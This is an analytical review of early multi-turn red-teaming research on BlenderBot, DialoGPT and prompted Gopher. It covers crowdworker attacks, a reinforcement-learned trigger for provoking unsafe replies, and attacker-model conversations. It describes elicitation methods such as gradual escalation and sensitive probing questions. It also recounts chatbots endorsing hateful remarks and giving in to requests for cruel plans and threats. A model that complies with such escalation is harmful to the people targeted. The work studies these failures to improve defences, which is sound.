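# Early Multi-Turn Attacks on Chatbots and What They Anticipated About Multi-Turn Jailbreaks

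## What are multi-turn attacks, and which chatbots were their first targets?

A multi-turn attack is an attempt, spread over several turns of one conversation, to make a chatbot produce output that its developers do not want. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. The attacker may be a person or a language model (a program that writes text by predicting it) that produces the user's messages. Such a model is called the attacker model, and the chatbot under attack is the target model. Multi-turn attacks are a form of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. *STAR* (2024) defines red teaming to include both single-shot attacks and repeated probing over an extended dialogue.

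Between 2020 and 2023, three research groups carried out early multi-turn attacks to draw offensive language out of chatbots. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, paid crowdworkers to chat with Facebook's BlenderBot and similar systems and provoke them into unsafe replies. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one copy of DeepMind's model Gopher attack another copy that was acting as a chatbot. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, trained a small chatbot to steer other chatbots, including Microsoft's DialoGPT, towards toxic replies. This report calls their method Chen et al.'s attack because their own name for it, ToxicChat, is also the name of an unrelated dataset.

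Later attackers usually attempt a jailbreak instead. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its training taught it to decline. In the multi-turn version, the attacker plans over several rounds. The red-teaming experiment in *Dialogue Action Tokens* (2024), for instance, has one language model try to lure another, step by step, into answering a harmful query.

The early attacks resemble the later ones on the surface, but it is a separate question which early findings held for later systems and which depended on targets with little or no trained refusal to overcome. These findings include that gradual escalation works, that earlier turns shape later replies, that a model can act as the attacker, and that a defence should check the whole conversation.

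### Tay

The early papers cite Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, as their motive. Hostile users got it to send racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers, according to Perez and colleagues, and Microsoft took it down. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one. Chen and colleagues also cite Tay, as does *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022), a study of single-message attacks on chatbots. It adds a second case, the South Korean chatbot Luda, which went offline in 2021 over hateful and sexually discriminatory remarks. The Tay incident explains why researchers worried about hostile users, but it produced no measurements, and the experiments all ran on other models.

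### How a reply depends on the conversation so far

For every reply, a chatbot of this kind receives the dialogue history, meaning all earlier messages in the conversation, and continues it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, describe the step for their own system: they join all the turns of a conversation into one long text and treat the next reply as its continuation. The model thus draws its *n*-th reply from the distribution

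p(reply n | message 1, reply 1, message 2, reply 2, …, message n)

where the upright bar means "given". The model writes the reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If *h* stands for the history and the reply consists of tokens r₁ to rₖ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

p(reply | h) = p(r₁ | h) × p(r₂ | h, r₁) × … × p(rₖ | h, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁)

The history appears in every factor. While message 1 is still part of *h*, it can shift the odds of each word the model writes, at the fifth turn as well as the first. Message 1 also has an indirect effect, because it influenced reply 1, which is now part of the history too. The attacker therefore writes one side of the conversation that the model continues and influences the other side, including any rude remarks the chatbot has already made.

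None of this would help an attacker if the models did not tend to carry on in the vein of what came before. They do. Xu and colleagues note that their models frequently copy the input, offensive language included. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, the paper that introduced BlenderBot, draw the consequence that clean training data would not be enough, since unsafe messages from a user could still provoke the model. Their own figures bear this out. They had the smallest BlenderBot continue two sets of conversations and ran a safety classifier over its replies. The classifier flagged 9.5% of them when the conversations came from Reddit and 1.6% when they came from ConvAI2, a set of friendly conversations between crowdworkers. The model was the same both times. (The comparison flatters the second figure somewhat, because ConvAI2 was among the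 data on which Roller and colleagues had trained the model.)

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, saw the same tendency when they had the Gopher family of models complete opening sentences from the web. More toxic openings led to more toxic continuations. Larger models matched the tone of the opening more closely than smaller ones, a trend that held up to about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, and the usual measure of its size).

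In one example, Chen and colleagues asked DialoGPT five questions, first separately and then in a single conversation. They scored each reply for toxicity from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. None of the replies to the separate questions was toxic, and the highest score was 0.450. In the single conversation, DialoGPT's first reply mentioned a team, and later replies kept returning to teams and coaching, even though the questions were about politics and other subjects. The second question got a milder reply than it had on its own (0.175 against 0.450), but the fifth drew an insult aimed at Jews (0.666 against 0.341). DialoGPT chose its words partly at random in this test, so one pair of runs cannot prove that the history caused the insult. But the talk of teams clearly came from the history, and the milder second reply suggests that earlier turns can lower a reply's toxicity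 as well as raise it.

### The three early targets

DialoGPT and BlenderBot are open-domain chatbots, trained to imitate human conversation on any topic. Si and colleagues write that such chatbots are prone to toxic replies because the range of topics is too wide to inspect and the training data usually come from social media.

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft made DialoGPT in 2019 by training GPT-2, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, on 147 million dialogues from Reddit. They took comment chains from 2005 to 2017 and counted each path from an opening post down to a last comment as one conversation. They left out many forums likely to contain offensive material and dropped examples whose replies matched a large blocklist of offensive phrases. They still warned that the model might agree with unethical or offensive statements, and they withheld the code that turns its predictions into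 replies because the output was occasionally toxic. One of their main reasons for releasing the model was to let others study such faults. The versions that Chen and colleagues attacked had 345 million and 762 million parameters, which was small even for the time.

Facebook AI Research released BlenderBot in 2020, in sizes from 90 million to 9.4 billion parameters. Roller and colleagues first trained it on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then on four much smaller sets of conversations that crowdworkers had written to show personality, empathy and knowledge, under instructions to avoid toxic or biased language. On the Reddit conversations described above, the classifier flagged 17.8% of the smallest model's replies before this second stage and 9.5% after it, compared with 18.5% of the replies that people had actually written there. The second stage thus about halved the rate but didn't remove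 what the model had learned from Reddit. Xu and colleagues worked with the 2.7-billion-parameter version, and Chen et al. attacked both that version and the smallest.

BlenderBot also had a short memory, which matters for an attack that relies on earlier turns. Roller and colleagues report a hard limit of 128 tokens of history. In their tests with people, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's replies averaged 21.3 tokens and the human messages 16.3, so a turn took up about 38 tokens and the model could take in a little over three turns at once. Chen and colleagues ran conversations of five turns. At those lengths, the opening message would have dropped out of the history before the last reply, and from then on it could affect the model only through the later messages and replies it had influenced. *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022), a study of the successor BlenderBot 2.0, lists failure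 to remember the previous conversation among the faults of the first version, the one the early attacks targeted. Not every lapse comes from the token limit. Roller and colleagues describe a model that is told about a user's dog and later asks what pets the user has, which they attribute to a missed inference when the earlier message is still within the 128 tokens.

The third target, Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, was not trained specifically for conversation. Gopher is a 280-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind trained on web pages, books, news and code, and only a written prompt placed before the dialogue history made it act as a chatbot. Rae and colleagues stress that the result is "still just a language model". They also trained a version on dialogue data, but human raters showed no overall preference between the two across 1,400 comparisons. Gopher was trained with a window of 2,048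 tokens, sixteen times BlenderBot's limit, so a conversation of ordinary length fits in it entirely.

None of the three chatbots had refusal training, which uses examples or rewards to teach a model to decline certain requests, so the attacks on them were not, strictly speaking, jailbreaks. An assistant such as ChatGPT has had this training, and an attacker must get past the refusals it has learned. An attacker of DialoGPT only had to find a conversation that the model would naturally continue with something offensive. BlenderBot's crowdworkers had modelled good manners, and Gopher's prompt mentioned that some questions were off limits, but neither is a substitute for training a model to refuse. After their attack, Perez and colleagues recommended adding examples, to the prompt or the training data, of a speaker rejecting the other's premise or declining to answer.

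### Toxicity scores and success rates

Most of the figures for DialoGPT and BlenderBot rest on the Perspective API, an automatic classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Rae and colleagues, who also used it, give its definition of a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The classifier gives a text a score between 0 and 1, which *GLaM* (2021) describes as the probability that people would see the text as toxic. The score therefore measures likelihood and gives little information about severity. Si and colleagues count a text as toxic at 0.5 or higher and Chen and colleagues above 0.5, which is in practice the same threshold.

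Chen and colleagues cite 92.9% agreement between Perspective and human judges on whether a text is toxic, but Perspective has two weaknesses here. First, classifiers of this sort can give high scores to harmless sentences that merely mention certain identity groups, as Rae and colleagues point out, and the early chatbots went wrong most often on race, gender and politics. Second, these studies used Perspective to judge each sentence alone. A reply that agrees with a hateful message may contain no offensive word, and DialoGPT's makers had warned about this kind of agreement. Perez and colleagues found that classifiers that ignored the dialogue history were inaccurate for their purpose. They trained their own classifier to read the history as well, using conversations collected by Xu and colleagues in which crowdworkers had marked the offensive messages. The percentages of "offensive" replies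 in their work and of "toxic" replies in Chen et al.'s were therefore measured with different classifiers.

The basic measure for any attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. For the early chatbots the judge was usually a classifier that looked for offensive language, while for a jailbreak it is a person or a model that decides whether the assistant gave help it should have declined. Chen and colleagues report two more specific rates. The toxic sentence generation rate is the share of conversations in which the target gives at least one toxic reply. The non-toxic-to-toxic rate is the share in which it gives a toxic reply to a non-toxic message. The second is stricter because a chatbot that answers an insult with an insult raises only the first.

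Both rates count conversations, whereas Si and colleagues count single messages and their replies, and the difference is large. Suppose a chatbot gives a toxic reply to 5% of messages, regardless of what came before. Over five turns, the chance of at least one toxic reply rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, only because the attacker gets five tries. Papers also count turns differently. Chen and colleagues count a message and its reply as one turn, but Xu and colleagues and Perez and colleagues count each message separately, so their 14-turn conversations and 16-turn dialogues have seven and eight turns by Chen and colleagues' count.

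## How did crowdworkers and trained triggers make BlenderBot and DialoGPT say offensive things?

Xu and colleagues wanted examples of chatbots failing under deliberate pressure, to measure the failures and to train better filters on them. They recruited crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked them to attack the chatbot while keeping the conversation natural. The worker spoke first, and a full conversation had 14 messages, or seven turns. After each reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, guessed how many people would object to it: almost nobody, less than 10% of the population, less than half or more than half. Three other workers then checked the labels.

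### The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection

The resulting collection, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, holds 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. The workers marked about 40% of the messages as offensive, and the bots wrote about a third of those. Since the bots wrote half of all messages, roughly one bot reply in four was offensive. In 4,581 conversations, or 79%, the bot gave at least one offensive reply. That is no more than repeated tries would produce, since each conversation had about seven bot replies, and seven independent tries with a one-in-four chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time.

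Workers either used offensive language themselves or asked questions meant to draw out an offensive answer. More than 42% of the conversations contained at least three such messages. When Xu and colleagues had other workers sort the offensive human messages by type, hate speech and veiled offensiveness were more common than personal attacks and profanity.

Bots replied offensively to about a third of the offensive messages, compared with 12.9% of the safe ones. These figures pool all the bots in the study, including several with safety filters, so an unprotected model would reply offensively more often to both kinds of message.

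Even so, asking workers to be less hostile helped the attack. Many had begun with profanity, which existing classifiers caught easily, so Xu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors at once change the odds of an event. Under the new instructions, the odds of an offensive human message fell by about 30%, but the odds of a reply that the workers checking the labels judged unsafe rose by about 20%. This is consistent with the 12.9% figure if the "safe" messages include a lot of small talk, which would hide the effect of well-chosen questions.

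The regression also shows that attacks succeeded more often later in a conversation. Each further message multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.15. If that trend is steady, the odds at the bot's seventh reply were about five times those at its first. Xu and colleagues think workers were finding the weak points of the particular bot they faced, and they advise making conversations long enough to allow this. But the workers' own messages also became more offensive as the conversation went on, and the regression did not adjust for that, so some of the rise may come from ruder users. These data also can't rule out that a history full of hostile messages makes the next reply worse by itself.

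Workers also got better at eliciting offensive replies with each conversation, and those who went on to do many were already better than the rest in their first.

### How often each bot failed

The workers attacked ten bots, most of them versions of BlenderBot with some safety measure added. Xu and colleagues warn against using the failure rates from these attacks to compare bots, because the workers' experience changed over time. For comparisons, they built a fixed test of 180 conversations, each cut off at some point. Every model wrote the next reply in each conversation, and three people judged each reply. The table gives results from both the attacks and the fixed test for the models without added safety measures. A dash means the workers did not attack that model.

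| Model | Offensive replies during the collection | Unsafe replies on the 180 fixed histories |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion parameters | 29.4% of 5,841 | 45.0% |
| The same model before its second training stage | – | 42.8% |
| DialoGPT | – | 47.2% |
| DialoGPT with a minimum reply length of 20 tokens | 46.6% of 940 | 38.3% |
| GPT-2 | – | 40.6% |

BlenderBot did better than the long-winded DialoGPT during the collection but worse on the fixed test, which may be due to how Xu and colleagues built the test. They took 30 conversations from each of six bots, all versions of BlenderBot, so the workers had fitted their messages to BlenderBot's weaknesses. Neither column ranks the models fairly, but they do support the conclusion that a determined person could get unsafe replies from any of these models between 30% and 50% of the time. DialoGPT's failures were more serious, with 22.8%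 of its replies on the fixed test falling into the category that most people would find unsafe, compared with 12.2% of BlenderBot's.

BlenderBot's second training stage, on polite conversations between crowdworkers, about halved the share of its replies that a classifier flagged in ordinary Reddit conversations. It made almost no difference on the adversarial histories, where 45.0% of replies were unsafe after that stage, compared with 42.8% before it. The polite training made BlenderBot less likely to start an offensive exchange but no better at handling one that a user had started. A separate classifier that screened the messages helped much more, cutting the unsafe share on the fixed test to 12.8%.

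Xu, Ju and colleagues' conference paper, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), describes "serious safety issues" in GPT-2, DialoGPT and BlenderBot. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), by some of the same researchers, includes the 180 dialogue histories in a set of tests for chatbots, under the name "Instigator (Tay) effect". It reports that the models it covers mostly gave more unsafe replies as the input became more hostile.

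The fixed test is easy to repeat, but it is a weaker attack than the live conversations that produced it. Each model writes a single reply to a conversation that a worker had with another bot, so the worker cannot react to what the model says.

### Copying and agreement

A chatbot trained to imitate human conversation tends to respond in two ways that help a hostile user. Xu and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen a good answer to an insult may repeat the insult. The model also tends to agree with whatever the user says, because people in the friendly conversations it imitates mostly go along with each other.

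In examples from the fixed test, the models both copied and endorsed offensive messages. When a user mocked old people, DialoGPT repeated the insult, and BlenderBot agreed with it before changing the subject to its dogs. When a user described going to the park to steal from people, both models replied that it sounded like fun. Probing questions can invite a model to express a dislike without giving it anything offensive to copy or endorse. When asked whether it had a least favourite country, BlenderBot named the United States and said that it hated living there.

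Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, directly measured whether chatbots agreed with the comments they replied to. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half chosen because a classifier predicted that the last comment was offensive. DialoGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, each added a reply to every thread. Five crowdworkers per thread marked which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards the comments before it.

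The human replies in these Reddit threads agreed with 41.62% of offensive comments and only 12.89% of safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it, so most replies come from people who share the view. Models trained on Reddit learn from those replies. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one, while the human users were about three times as likely.

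Two trained annotators judged replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. DialoGPT agreed with the comment in 21.2% of cases, and 26.0% of its replies were offensive. BlenderBot, which was not part of the original 2,000 threads, agreed more often (26.0%) but was offensive less often (13.6%). Most of its replies were mild and sympathetic, but it often began by telling the user they were right. These figures are more reliable than those from the crowdworkers, who often disagreed with each other about stance.

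BlenderBot's 13.6% on the Reddit conversations is far below its 45.0% on the adversarial histories. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the judges and definitions differed, but a lower figure on Reddit is to be expected, since the Reddit users were talking to each other while the crowdworkers were trying to make a chatbot fail.

Training a chatbot on safe replies may make it agree with offensive comments more often. When Baheti and colleagues trained DialoGPT further on replies that a classifier had marked as safe, the share of offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but the share that agreed with an offensive comment rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. Classifiers produced these figures, and the stance classifier tended to miss agreement. Both rates fell only when the training replies were neutral as well as safe. Filtering out offensive phrases also left some offensive replies.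 DialoGPT's developers had removed training examples containing such phrases, but the model still gave offensive replies, of which just 3.35% contained profanity, compared with 66.47% of those by Reddit users.

A chatbot's agreement with a hostile user is also hard to detect. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) call this "toxicity agreement" and class it among replies that are harmless on their own but unsafe in context. They found that the Perspective API and similar tools struggle to detect such replies, and that all the chatbots they tested, including BlenderBot and DialoGPT, had more trouble avoiding them than avoiding openly offensive ones. BlenderBot was comparatively safe overall. Many early studies counted openly offensive sentences, so they probably understate how often chatbots went along with hostile users, especially for the politer chatbots.

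### A learned trigger for the next message

Yu and Sagae (2021), in *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*, argue that crowdworkers are expensive, that a developer can't hire them again for every new model, and that they fall back on obvious tricks such as hate speech, often without regard to the conversation's topic. Yu and Sagae wanted a method that would write a sensible next message for a given conversation and still draw an unsafe reply.

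Their attacker is BlenderBot itself, in a small version with 365 million parameters. The model plays both sides of the conversation, and its parameters never change. The only thing that training adjusts is a trigger, *t*, a set of numbers placed in front of the dialogue history in the form the model uses internally (a "hidden state"). Like the history itself, the trigger can influence every word that BlenderBot writes. With *h* for the history, *x* for the new user message and *y* for the reply, the attack has two steps:

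1. Write the user message with the trigger in place: *x* is drawn from p(x | t, h).
2. Remove the trigger and let the ordinary model answer: *y* is drawn from p(y | h, x).

The reply therefore comes from an unmodified BlenderBot given only ordinary text. Yu and Sagae use a classifier, trained mostly on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection and an earlier set of offensive messages, to judge whether *y* is unsafe.

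The usual way to train the trigger is to follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change in *t* would raise the classifier's "unsafe" score. But the words of *x* are sampled at random, and a gradient can't pass back through that sampling. In their first version, Yu and Sagae get around this by also keeping the trigger in place during training when the model generates the reply, so that *t* affects *y* directly and the gradient can reach *t* through *y*. The drawback is that the trigger may learn to corrupt the reply directly, which is useless once step 2 removes the trigger.

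Their other versions use reinforcement learning, which needs no such path. The model writes a message, gets an ordinary reply, and receives a reward that depends on the classifier's score *r*(y) for that reply. The training algorithm then makes messages with high rewards more likely. The reward is

R(x) = r(y) − β · log [ p(x | t, h) / p(x | h) ]

The second term penalizes messages that BlenderBot would have been unlikely to write without the trigger, which keeps the messages fluent. β changes during training to hold the drift near a target. This reward does not discourage the easy solution of insulting the chatbot, so the last version subtracts a further penalty, w · r(x), with w set to 0.2, whenever the classifier finds the user message itself unsafe.

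Yu and Sagae tested the triggers on three-message histories from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, and human judges rated about 150 examples per method.

| Writer of the user message | Unsafe replies | Unsafe user messages | Language quality of the messages (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot without a trigger | 9.21% | 16.45% | 3.98 |
| Trigger trained with gradients | 21.71% | 26.97% | 3.01 |
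| Trigger trained by reinforcement learning | 22.37% | 23.68% | 3.53 |
| The same, with a penalty on unsafe messages | 26.32% | 17.11% | 3.88 |

With the penalty, unsafe replies nearly tripled, from about 14 to about 40, while the user messages stayed about as safe and fluent as the ones BlenderBot wrote unaided. That increase is too large to put down to chance. The three triggers differed from one another by only a handful of examples, too few to establish that the penalty improved the attack. The experiment does show that an attack can avoid hostile messages with little or no loss of effectiveness.

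The classifier gave the penalised trigger's messages an average 39.48% probability of being unsafe, against 23.64% for BlenderBot's own, but the human judges saw hardly any difference. The trigger may have learned to produce borderline messages, or the classifier may react to sensitive topics that people don't mind.

Yu and Sagae also argue that their messages expose deeper faults than the crowdworkers' did, because only 12.9% of the crowdworkers' safe messages drew an offensive reply. Their figures are not enough to establish this, since their 26.32% rate of unsafe replies covers both safe and unsafe messages. The rate for the trigger's safe messages alone could be anywhere from 11% to 32%, depending on how often unsafe messages drew unsafe replies, and that range includes 12.9%. The crowdworkers' rate also includes replies from bots with safety filters, which Yu and Sagae's target did not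 have.

Training one of these triggers took about two hours on a single consumer graphics card, which is cheaper than paying people for thousands of conversations. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it suits a developer testing a model better than an outsider who can only type messages. Yu and Sagae had to stop the training early because, with more steps, the reward kept rising but the messages became less coherent and began to share a few recurring phrases.

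Yu and Sagae's method doesn't plan a conversation. The history *h* comes from a stored dialogue between a crowdworker and a bot, so it may already contain some of the groundwork, including hostile messages, before the trigger is used. The reward depends only on the next reply. An attacker who planned would choose a whole series of messages x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for their effect on the last reply, and might accept a harmless answer at the second turn because it made an offensive one more likely at the fifth. The crowdworkers were free to do this over their seven turns, though the collection doesn't record how many did. One could run the trigger again at every turn, but each message would still be chosen only for its effect on the next reply.

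## What happened to prompted Gopher as a hostile conversation went on?

Yu and Sagae used a trigger to generate one message for a conversation that other people had already had. In February 2022, Perez and colleagues published an experiment in which a language model held whole conversations with Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, responding to each of the chatbot's replies. Offensive replies became more common as these conversations went on, and a reply was more likely to be offensive if the ones before it had been. The researchers concluded that offensive replies "beget" more of them. The results don't establish this, because the second pattern could also appear even if no reply influenced the next.

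### Gopher's prompt

Gopher behaved like a polite assistant only because of a prompt of about 800 tokens. In it, Rae and colleagues described an assistant that is respectful, polite, inclusive and truthful, then wrote both sides of thirteen sample exchanges between the assistant and a user. In these exchanges, the assistant declines to compare two American presidents and says it was trained not to have opinions on political, social or religious issues, although no such training had taken place. It sends a user with a tingling leg to a doctor, and it avoids the stereotype when the user offers a word analogy that invites a sexist answer.

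The user in the prompt's exchanges is friendly. They quiz the assistant, praise it and apologise for typing gibberish, but never insult it or invite it to agree with something hateful. The prompt therefore contains no example of how to answer a hostile user.

The software labels each message with its speaker, adds a final label for Gopher, and cuts the reply off where the model starts to write the user's next message. Gopher is in effect continuing a script, and its character is polite only because of the earlier lines. The prompt leaves about 1,250 tokens of Gopher's context window for the conversation. That is enough for sixteen messages averaging up to 78 tokens, so the opening message would normally still be in the window when Gopher wrote its last reply.

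Rae and colleagues print two conversations that open with the same question about how to make someone's life hell. In one, Gopher called the question horrible and steered the user over several turns towards friends, a doctor or a psychologist. In the other, it only asked whether the user was sure. The user replied that it was fine just this once, and Gopher offered two cruel plans, one of which ended in murder. The researchers picked these conversations as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often Gopher gave in, only that one mild push could be enough.

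Gopher sometimes mentioned the prompt's rules while breaking them. One reply to Perez and colleagues began by saying that Gopher was ignoring the request not to discuss political, social and religious issues. This makes sense if the model is continuing a script, since a script can plausibly include a character who openly breaks the rules.

Rae and colleagues took 2,000 questions from web text, 500 from each quarter of the Perspective API's toxicity scale, and had prompted Gopher models of different sizes answer each one 25 times. With the prompt, the toxicity of the replies did not rise with model size, as it had without the prompt. From 117 million parameters upwards, it tended to fall slightly as models grew, except after the most toxic questions. The researchers suggest that larger models may take better account of the prompt's description of a respectful assistant, and note that another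 group had found the same effect with different models and a different toxicity classifier.

This result only compares models with one another, so models of every size could still be fairly toxic. The test also stops after a single question and reply, and its designers call it "quite a straightforward stress-test". In the single-question experiments that preceded the conversations, Perez and colleagues got offensive replies from Gopher to 3.7% of half a million ordinary questions, and to more than 40% of the questions from an attacker model trained to elicit such replies.

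### Gopher against Gopher

For the conversations, one copy of Gopher acted as the attacker model and wrote the user's messages, while another copy was the usual prompted chatbot. They alternated for up to eight turns. If xᵢ is the attacker's *i*-th message and yᵢ the reply to it, the two steps are:

1. The attacker writes xᵢ, drawn from p(xᵢ | attacker's prompt, x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁).
2. The target writes yᵢ, drawn from p(yᵢ | target's prompt, x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ).

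Each copy reads the whole conversation but not the other's prompt. The attacker samples its words a little more freely than the target, which makes its messages more varied.

At each step, this attacker writes a message that the user in such a conversation might plausibly write next. It was not trained on conversations, receives no reward when the target says something offensive, and does not plan later turns. The attack is much simpler than Yu and Sagae's and has no access to the target's internals, but the attacker can adapt to each reply.

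Perez and colleagues compared four ways of setting up the attacker:

| Condition | What the attacker model reads before the conversation | Its first message |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (a description without examples) | A description of a user who tries to provoke Gopher subtly, without being too offensive themselves | Written by the attacker |
| Conditional zero-shot | The same description | A question from the single-question experiments |
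| Stochastic few-shot (a few examples, picked at random) | The description and two example conversations | Written by the attacker |
| Non-adversarial | Gopher's own polite prompt | Written by the attacker |

The researchers took the example conversations from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, using only the 85 in which the bot gave at least seven offensive replies, so the bot was offensive almost from start to finish. The non-adversarial condition is a baseline in which the same model writes both sides but nothing prompts the user to be provocative.

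The researchers generated 4,000 conversations in each condition. A quarter of them ended before the eighth turn because the attacker produced the blank line that marks the end of a dialogue.

The classifier, a 1.4-billion-parameter relative of Gopher that read the conversation history, counted a reply as offensive when it assigned a probability of at least 50%. It matched crowdworkers' labels on 84.5% of messages in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. That leaves considerable room for error, especially where offensive replies are rare and a few false positives make up a large share of the count.

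### More offensive replies at later turns

Perez and colleagues found that the share of Gopher's replies that were offensive tended to increase over the conversation in all three adversarial conditions. This is the share at each turn, so the increase is not just the effect of giving the attacker more tries. They do not claim a similar increase for the non-adversarial conversations. They plotted the results as curves with 95% confidence intervals and described the trends in words, without percentages. They conclude that testing over several turns exposes harmful behaviour that does not occur in the first turn.

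They then measured how often a reply was offensive when the previous *n* replies had all been offensive, for *n* from 1 to 7. In every condition, the longer the run of offensive replies, the more likely the next reply was to be offensive too.

### Do offensive replies "beget" more?

The word "beget" implies that one offensive reply helps cause the next. That may be true, since Gopher's earlier replies are part of its input and it tends to continue in the same tone. But conversations also differ from one another, and those differences alone can make offensive replies cluster in some of them.

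Suppose that replies have no influence on one another at all. In 90% of conversations each reply has a 2% chance of being offensive. In the other 10%, perhaps because the attacker has hit on a bad subject, each reply has a 50% chance. Across all conversations, the chance that a reply is offensive is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, or 6.8%.

The chance that two replies in a row are offensive is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.02536. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that a reply is offensive when the one before it was:

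0.02536 / 0.068 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

One offensive reply has made the next more than five times as likely, although by assumption it did nothing to cause it. It only makes it probable that the conversation belongs to the bad 10%. The same calculation for longer runs gives:

| Offensive replies in a row so far | Share of these cases that come from the bad 10% | Chance that the next reply is offensive |
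|---|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | 10% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 74% | 37.3% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 50.0% |

The chance stops at 50% here because no conversation has a higher rate than that. With a smoother spread of rates it would keep climbing. In general, if *p* is the rate of a given conversation and E stands for the average over all conversations, then

P(next reply offensive | previous *n* offensive) = E[pⁿ⁺¹] / E[pⁿ].

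This ratio can't fall as *n* grows, whatever the mix of rates, and it rises whenever the conversations have two or more different rates above zero. Independent replies would therefore also produce a curve that climbs with the length of the run.

The conversations in the experiment probably differed a lot. In the stochastic few-shot condition, each attacker read a different random pair of examples, and in the conditional zero-shot condition, each conversation began with a different question. In another part of their study, Perez and colleagues generated question templates and put the names of 918 groups of people into each. The most effective templates drew offensive replies more than half the time, while others rarely did. Those templates started from offensive questions, so they are more extreme than a typical opening message, but a 50% rate for some subjects is still plausible.

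Offensive replies could still cause further ones. The clustering could reflect both this influence and differences between conversations, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. The advice the researchers drew from it, to stop offensive dialogues as early as possible, holds either way, because a conversation with one offensive reply is likely to produce more.

### What else could explain the rise over turns

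Differences between conversations don't explain the other result. In the example above, the chance of an offensive reply is 6.8% at both the first and eighth turns, so something has to change during the conversation for the rate to go up.

One possible cause is the attacker's own messages. Offensive questions are much more likely to get offensive replies. By a rough estimate from the single-question experiments, about 35% of the few-shot attacker's offensive questions drew an offensive reply, compared with about 6% of its harmless ones. If the attacker became ruder or more pointed as the conversation went on, Gopher's replies would get worse even if it reacted to each message as it would have at the start.

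Perez and colleagues print a conversation that fits this explanation. The attacker says it is furious with someone, and Gopher offers to help write an angry email. Gopher then brings up swear words, which invites the attacker to ask for something hurtful. The attacker goes on to ask for something that will make the person feel stupid, and finally for a threat, and Gopher agrees to each request in a few words. Its replies hardly change and contain no abuse, but they become more offensive because the attacker's requests escalate, and a classifier that reads the history can detect this.

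The conversation history could also affect Gopher's replies more directly. In another printed conversation, the attacker accuses Gopher of being rude on a forum, although its only reply so far had been polite. Gopher answers with profanity and plays an angry young man for the rest of the conversation. The attacker stays fairly mild, at one point advising it that so much anger is bad for the health, so the attacker's hostility can't explain the later replies. Once the history contains a foul-mouthed character called Gopher, more of the same is the most likely continuation, and the 800 tokens of polite examples no longer outweigh it. But the accusation also stays in the history, and it may have caused the later replies without any influence from Gopher's own rude ones.

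In a third conversation, the attacker plays a student who finds the tests too easy. The classifier marked most of Gopher's replies as offensive but none of the student's messages. Gopher calls the student dumb in its first reply, so this conversation doesn't support either explanation for a rise. It is closer to the bad 10% of conversations in the example, which go wrong at once and stay that way.

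Part of the rise may come from the way the experiment counted replies. If the conversations that ended early were mostly harmless, the ones left at later turns would be worse on average, even if no conversation had deteriorated. If a quarter of conversations dropped out, this effect could raise the offensive reply rate by at most one-third (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33), and only if none of the dropped conversations would have had offensive replies. A steeper rise would need another cause.

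The classifier is another possible cause, because it had learned to use a message's position in the conversation. When the researchers first ran it, it marked the attacker's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as Gopher's replies. They traced this to the training data, the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which crowdworkers wrote the odd-numbered messages and these were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive. Adding "Hello" as the first message moved the attacker's questions to even positions, and the share marked as offensive fell by a factor of 3.5.

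That correction dealt with whose turn it was. But Xu and colleagues had found that bot replies in the same collection became more likely to be unsafe as a conversation went on, so a classifier trained on it could also have learned to associate later turns with unsafe replies. It would then have scored a late reply as slightly more offensive than the same reply at an early turn. This could have exaggerated the rise but probably isn't its main cause, because it would have affected the polite conversations as well, and the researchers report the trend only for the adversarial ones. A classifier that reads the history may also be more likely to label a reply "offensive" when the preceding messages were offensive, which would strengthen the clustering.

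A fairly simple experiment could separate these causes. Gopher generates text partly at random, so the same history sometimes leads to an offensive reply and sometimes to a harmless one. A researcher could collect many histories where both happened, continue the conversation from each reply and compare what follows. Since everything before the reply is identical, a lasting difference would have to come from the reply.

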